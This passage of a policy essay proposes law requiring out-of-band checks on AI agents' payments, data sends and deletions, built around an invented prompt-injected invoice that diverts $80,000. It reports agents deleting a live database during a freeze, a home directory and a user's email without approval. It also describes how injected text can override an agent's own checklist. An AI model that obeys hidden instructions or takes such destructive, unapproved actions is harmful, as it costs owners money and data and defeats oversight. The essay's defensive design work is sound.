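*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out a gap in the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require deployers to guard against someone hijacking an agent.

A law could cover agents according to how independently they work. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, propose five levels, drawing on British law for self-driving vehicles. At the lowest two, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and its user stays mostly liable. At the highest, an agent works almost alone and its developer bears more of the liability. The invoice agent is hard to place because its task is narrow but nobody supervises it. Its level could also change whenever the manager switched approvals on or off.

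A simpler rule would cover any software that reads untrusted input and can take a listed action before a person sees the action. It would not cover a script that pays the same rent to the same landlord every month.

The list of actions is harder to write. Yao would require confirmation for anything irreversible, financially material, legally consequential or affecting a third party. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety study of OpenClaw, treats every deletion, financial transaction and outbound message as high-stakes. But an office agent may send hundreds of emails a day, and people who have to approve that many requests soon stop reading them. A first version of the law could cover only:

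- payments to an account that the payer hasn't used before, or whose details have changed;
- messages that send identity numbers or bank details outside the organisation;
- permanent deletion of other people's records.

In the invented example, the manager's agent makes 2,000 payments a year. If 5 percent go to new or changed accounts, the staff would check 100 payments, or about two a week. At five minutes each and $40 an hour, the checks would cost $333 a year, a quarter of the cost of approving every payment. The short list would miss some expensive mistakes, such as the sponsorship that an agent agreed to at Davos, which was a contract rather than a payment.

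### Which checks would it require?

Before an agent paid a new account, someone at the firm would have to call the contractor, at a phone number the firm already had, to confirm the account number. The bank or the payment software would hold the money until then, so the agent couldn't skip the check.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a type of check in which software specifies the intended result before anything happens, compares the proposed action with it, and refuses whatever it can't verify. This causes some false alarms, but a late payment is easier to put right than a stolen one. For the property manager, the check works only if the intended account number comes from the contractor's file. The invoice shows the thief's account, so if the software copied the number from there, it would approve the theft.

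A small deployer can't build such a check itself. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), agents have no standard mechanism for authorising each action before it happens, so either the model decides whether to act or the vendor's software applies improvised tests. The law would therefore have to make vendors supply the check.

The law shouldn't accept a check that the agent carries out on itself. *Your Agent, Their Asset* includes such a checklist, in which the agent asks whether its owner clearly instructed the action, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a soft word such as "routine" hides what the action does. These are good questions, and asking whether the payment could be undone might have saved the $80,000. But the model reads the checklist in the same input as the thief's text, which may persuade it to ignore the answers.

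A fixed rule could hold any message containing an identity number until a person approves the recipient. When an agent deletes something, the software could keep a recoverable copy for 30 days, which would take nobody's time. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong and ran a command that deletes everything in the user's home directory. Someone approving that command could easily have missed the mistake, but a backup copy would have made it harmless.

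Yao would let users knowingly relax some confirmations, but not give blanket permission for acts with legal consequences. That rule suits people risking their own money. But the property manager would be waiving a check that protects the building's owner, so the law should also require the owner's consent.

The list leaves out screening and review by a second model. Both are useful, but neither has a stable test that a statute could refer to. A firm would still have to use them when reasonable care required it.

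### What would others have to do in return?

A contractor's call is useful because the gas company has some idea where its pipe is. With agents, several companies each know something useful. Developers know how often their models obey hidden instructions, vendors know how their products handle approvals, and banks can find out whose name is on an account. The law could give each of them a duty:

- Developers would publish results from a common test and promptly tell vendors about attacks that work.
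- Vendors would sell agents with the required checks switched on, and pass warnings to their customers.
- Banks would offer to hold payments to new accounts, and would warn a person when the name and number don't match.

A shared service could collect reports of successful attacks and of the accounts that thieves used, then send them to every vendor and bank. Developers and vendors would pay for it, as utilities pay for New Jersey's one-call centre. New Jersey also requires utilities to record all damage to their lines and update the regulator every quarter. A similar duty on vendors would help regulators count how often injections cause losses. The service would have to give vendors time to respond before publishing details, because other thieves could use a working attack.

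These duties would need penalties. A gas company wants its pipe marked because an unmarked pipe may get broken, but a developer may lose nothing when a building owner loses money. The law could make a vendor that withheld a warning pay the manager's loss, even if its contract capped its liability, just as New Jersey makes utilities pay for the harm their missing marks cause.

When several parties have duties, each might rely on the others to meet them. In a Nebraska case summarised in Justia's *Village of Hallam v. L.G. Barcus & Sons*, the general contractor had followed the one-call act, but another company, Barcus, hadn't, and its digging ruptured a village's sewer lines. The state's Supreme Court held that Barcus couldn't use someone else's compliance to excuse its own failure. Similarly, a manager shouldn't be able to avoid its duty by producing the vendor's certificate.

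The law would also have to say what happens when both sides are at fault. Suppose the manager skipped the call, the vendor withheld a warning, and a jury blamed them equally. The manager repays the owner and then sues the vendor. Haykel, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts how many states follow each rule for claimants who were partly at fault. Under the ordinary rules for negligence, the manager could recover $40,000 in 35 states. It would get nothing in ten states that bar a claimant who is half to blame, or in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, where any fault defeats the claim. A statute that gives duties to both sides should replace these differing rules with one that reduces recovery in proportion to the claimant's fault, as Pennsylvania's one-call act does for damaged lines.

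### What record would prove that someone did the check?

For each covered action, the software would save the text the agent had read, the action it proposed, the settings in force, and who approved it and when. It would store this record where the agent couldn't change it. New Jersey's one-call centre keeps its tickets for seven years. A firm that kept all its email that long would create a new target for thieves, so the duty to keep records should apply only to covered actions.

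A general duty to keep logs might not produce much proof. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* examines nine real incidents for what records could have shown. In one, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. A log would have identified the violation only if the company had beforehand labelled the database tool as destructive.

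Another of the nine is the deletion of Summer Yue's email. Yue thought the agent had lost the instruction to wait when it summarised its conversation history. A record could have proved that each deletion lacked approval only if the software had stored Yue's consent separately and the agent had used a dedicated tool for deleting messages. If the agent had used a general command line, the record could have shown an unapproved command but not which emails it deleted. A statute should therefore specify what a record must contain, or tell a standards body to do so.

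Senator Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would have NIST identify or develop open protocols for giving and withdrawing consent and for verifying what agents did, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports that the bill would also bar an agent from handing its authority to another agent without permission. Without that limit, the record of a payment might stop where one agent passed it to another.

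*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and calls for infrastructure that would connect every agent to a legally responsible person in real time. This would help a tenant whose Social Security number an unknown agent had emailed to a stranger. The building's owner doesn't need it, because the bank account already identifies the manager.

### Who would update the list, and who would be exempt?

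Legislatures often wait for a disaster before requiring checks. California enacted its first comprehensive one-call law in 1982. In 2004 a contractor in Walnut Creek hit a badly marked petrol pipeline and five people died. According to California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, lawmakers then required utilities and excavators to meet on site before anyone dug within ten feet of a high-priority line.

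An agency could change a list of checks much faster. It could review the list every year. Because agencies find it easier to add requirements than to remove them, each item could lapse after two years unless the agency renewed it.

Another option is to let private bodies set the tests. Haykel describes a California bill, SB 813, that would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit AI developers. Developers that passed would get a defence in some lawsuits. Haykel worries that these organisations would compete for customers by being lenient, and that the attorney general might lack the expertise to recognise outdated methods. An audit could also become obsolete within weeks. These problems are smaller for a short list of payment checks than for a full safety audit, but they are a good reason to put a public agency in charge of the list.

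Individuals using an agent for their own affairs should be exempt, because the person who would do the check is usually the person at risk. Vendors would still have to sell them agents with the checks switched on. Small firms shouldn't be exempt, since they often hold other people's money and can't afford to replace it, but they need a check that one person can carry out. Choice Escrow had too few staff for two-person approval, but one employee can phone a contractor as a check.

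In an emergency, the law should let an agent close a valve in a flooding building or freeze an account without a prior check, as long as someone reports the action soon afterwards. This exception should almost never cover payments to new accounts, because thieves often pretend that a payment is urgent.

An exemption from the list shouldn't remove the ordinary duty of care. National Law Review's *Call Before You Dig* (2026) describes a Kansas case in which an oil and gas company drilled an anchor ten inches from a gas pipeline without calling the pipeline's owner. The pipeline wasn't damaged, but its owner sued for the cost of reducing the gas flow and inspecting the pipeline. In March 2026 a federal court ruled that the state's one-call statute didn't apply to the drilling, but left it to a jury to decide whether reasonable care had required a call anyway.

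### What would happen to a firm that skipped a check?

The table compares four possible legal effects in a case where the building's owner sues the manager for negligence over the $80,000 and has no separate contract claim. In the last column, the manager phoned the contractor's usual number, but the thief had taken over the line and confirmed the false account.

| Legal effect | The manager skipped the call | The manager called, but the thief got through |
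|---|---|---|
| Fine | The manager pays the state. The owner must still prove negligence to recover anything. | No fine. The owner must prove that the manager was careless in some other way. |
| Automatic breach | The owner doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must prove that a call would probably have stopped the theft. | The owner must prove some other carelessness. |
| Rebuttable presumption of negligence and causation | The manager owes $80,000 unless it can disprove one of them. | The owner must prove some other carelessness. |
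| Loss of a safe harbour | The manager loses its protection, but the owner must still prove the whole case. | The owner recovers nothing. |

Only a fine can punish a firm before anyone loses money. The manager saves $333 a year by not making the calls. New Jersey's ordinary one-call fines can reach $2,500 a day, up to $25,000 for a related series of violations. With a $2,500 fine, skipping the calls would save money unless the regulator caught at least 13 percent of violators each year, or 1.3 percent with a $25,000 fine. But the fine goes to the state, so a firm with little money may have even less left to pay the owner.

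The main difference between automatic breach and a presumption is who has to prove causation. Under automatic breach, the owner must show that the missing check would probably have stopped the theft, while under a presumption the manager must show that it probably wouldn't have. If the evidence suggests that the check stops exactly half of such thefts, neither can meet that burden, so the owner loses under automatic breach and the manager pays under the presumption.

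If the check were a simple approval on screen, the manager could try to rebut the presumption with evidence, such as Anthropic's study of paid testers, that people usually approve even dangerous requests. A firm with inattentive staff would then have a better defence than one with careful staff. The law could prevent this by requiring courts to assume that a careful person would have done the check. A careful person who phoned the real contractor would have learned that the account number was wrong, so the manager would nearly always lose.

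Haykel suggests a presumption against developers. The victim would first have to show that an injury resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer would then have to prove that it had complied or, where no standard existed, that it had used reasonable safeguards. This would help the victim prove carelessness, but the victim would still have to connect the departure to the injury. New Jersey's version is more useful to the building's owner because it covers causation too.

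A complete safe harbour is the worst of the four for the owner. A firm that skips the check is no worse off than under ordinary negligence law, and a firm that does the check pays nothing, even if it was careless in other ways. The safe harbour could also discourage precautions the law doesn't list, such as a filter, because the check alone would fully protect the firm.

Haykel proposes narrower shields. One would cap the damages that a certified developer could owe. Another would protect a developer from its customers but not from outsiders. If the vendor had this second protection, the manager couldn't sue it. The building's owner could, but the economic loss rule would usually block the claim unless the statute also set that rule aside.

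### Could a fund pay when the check fails?

In the last column of the table, the owner probably bears the loss under all four rules. Haykel suggests combining penalties and incentives with a compensation fund, for example by giving immunity only to companies that pass an outside audit and contribute to the fund.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a useful model. It pays victims when the responsible party can't or won't, then tries to recover the money. A fund for agents could repay the owner's $80,000, then try to recover it from the manager if the manager had skipped the call. If the manager had done everything on the list, the fund would bear the loss. This would preserve much of the incentive to make the call, though the fund could recover at most $15,000 from a manager who had only that much.

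The price depends on how common these thefts are. In the invented example, the fund, like an insurer, would have to charge each firm at least $16,000 a year. If a costly injection reached each firm only once in ten years, the charge would be $1,600. Nobody has the data to choose between such figures, so Haykel proposes a national system for reporting incidents and small pilot schemes, perhaps starting with unauthorised transactions by financial agents. Participation in the fund would have to be compulsory, because companies with the safest agents would otherwise leave to avoid paying for others' losses.

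### Is sending a payment enough like digging a hole?

Pipes don't change position to avoid being marked, but thieves would study the list and look for ways around it. They could split $80,000 into small payments, so the rule for new accounts shouldn't have a minimum amount. They could also use a hidden instruction to replace the contractor's phone number on file, so changing a phone number would need the same confirmation as changing an account. With these additions, the call should remain useful because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The comparison with pipes is much weaker for screening, which does depend on recognising it.

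One objection is that utilities usually know roughly where their lines are, but nobody can mark the next hostile sentence in advance. For a payment, the firm can ask the contractor whether the account is theirs, without having to find the hostile sentence. This answers the objection for payments but not for most other actions. If an agent is about to send a tenant's records to a stranger, there may be nobody obvious to call.

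The utilities' knowledge is also far from perfect, since missing or inaccurate marks caused more than a quarter of the damage reported in 2025. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure cites CenturyLink, a telecommunications provider in Minnesota, as a company that failed to comply after receiving notice. Vendors and developers lose less from a theft than a utility does from a broken line, so they may be even slower to respond.

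A dig is a single job, but an agent may act thousands of times a day, and *Look Before You Leap* points out that a person can't audit every action of a fast agent. However, one check can cover many actions, as one notice does for a contractor's digging. A New Jersey notice stays valid for 45 business days, and federal pipeline rules require further notices as the work progresses, according to Modern Contractor Solutions. The manager could similarly confirm an account once and keep paying it until the details changed. That works because most payments go to the same contractors. It would work less well for a coding agent, which runs many different commands, because approval of one command is little evidence that the next is safe.

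### A precise rule or a general duty of care?

Instead of a rule that lists the required checks, a legislature could set a standard of reasonable care. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply.

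A precise rule is therefore a better investment when many people face the same question. Suppose that writing a rule for payments to new accounts costs $2 million a year more than leaving the matter to the courts, but each firm would spend $50 learning what the rule requires instead of $500 on legal advice about reasonable care. The rule is cheaper overall if it applies to more than 4,444 firms. With 10,000 property managers, it would save $2.5 million a year.

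For filters, a rule could cost more than it saves. If attackers forced the agency to rewrite the rule every three months, at $2 million each time, the rewrites would cost $8 million a year, while the rule would save $4.5 million in advice. These figures are invented too, but they show why it makes sense to have a rule for calls and a standard for filters.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. Many small firms wouldn't spend $500 on legal advice, so they would have to guess what a standard requires. Yao argues that courts can more easily see whether an agent has a confirmation step than judge whether its output was reasonable.

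Developers have the expertise and money to deal with a vaguer duty. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles for the most advanced AI models, closely supervising how developers apply them, and adding specific rules over time. They reason that many safety practices are still new, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. Their argument depends on developers being able to handle the uncertainty, and a property manager with three employees is much less able to do so.

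Under a standard, a regulator can learn about firms' costs from what they do, then set a better requirement. But a large firm can change its behaviour to influence that requirement, as Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) point out in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. A few companies supply most of the models that businesses use, so each might avoid getting too far ahead if its progress would raise the legal minimum. Requiring developers to publish results from a common test would make this harder to hide, but wouldn't remove the incentive.

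Specific rules also encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of such rules, along with becoming outdated. An employee could record a call to the contractor without making one. An inspector could test for that by sending the firm a fake change of bank details and seeing whether anyone phoned, which would reveal more than reading the firm's policy.

Digging law already combines a rule with a general duty. The federal pipeline rule requires excavators to call and wait for the marks, then "take all practicable steps" to avoid damage. Following it doesn't protect them from negligence claims. A similar law for agents would let the building's owner argue that a manager who had phoned the contractor should also have used a filter. The manager would have less certainty than under a complete safe harbour, but its fixed obligations would be modest: about two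 phone calls a week, a bank setting, and records that the vendor's software keeps automatically.
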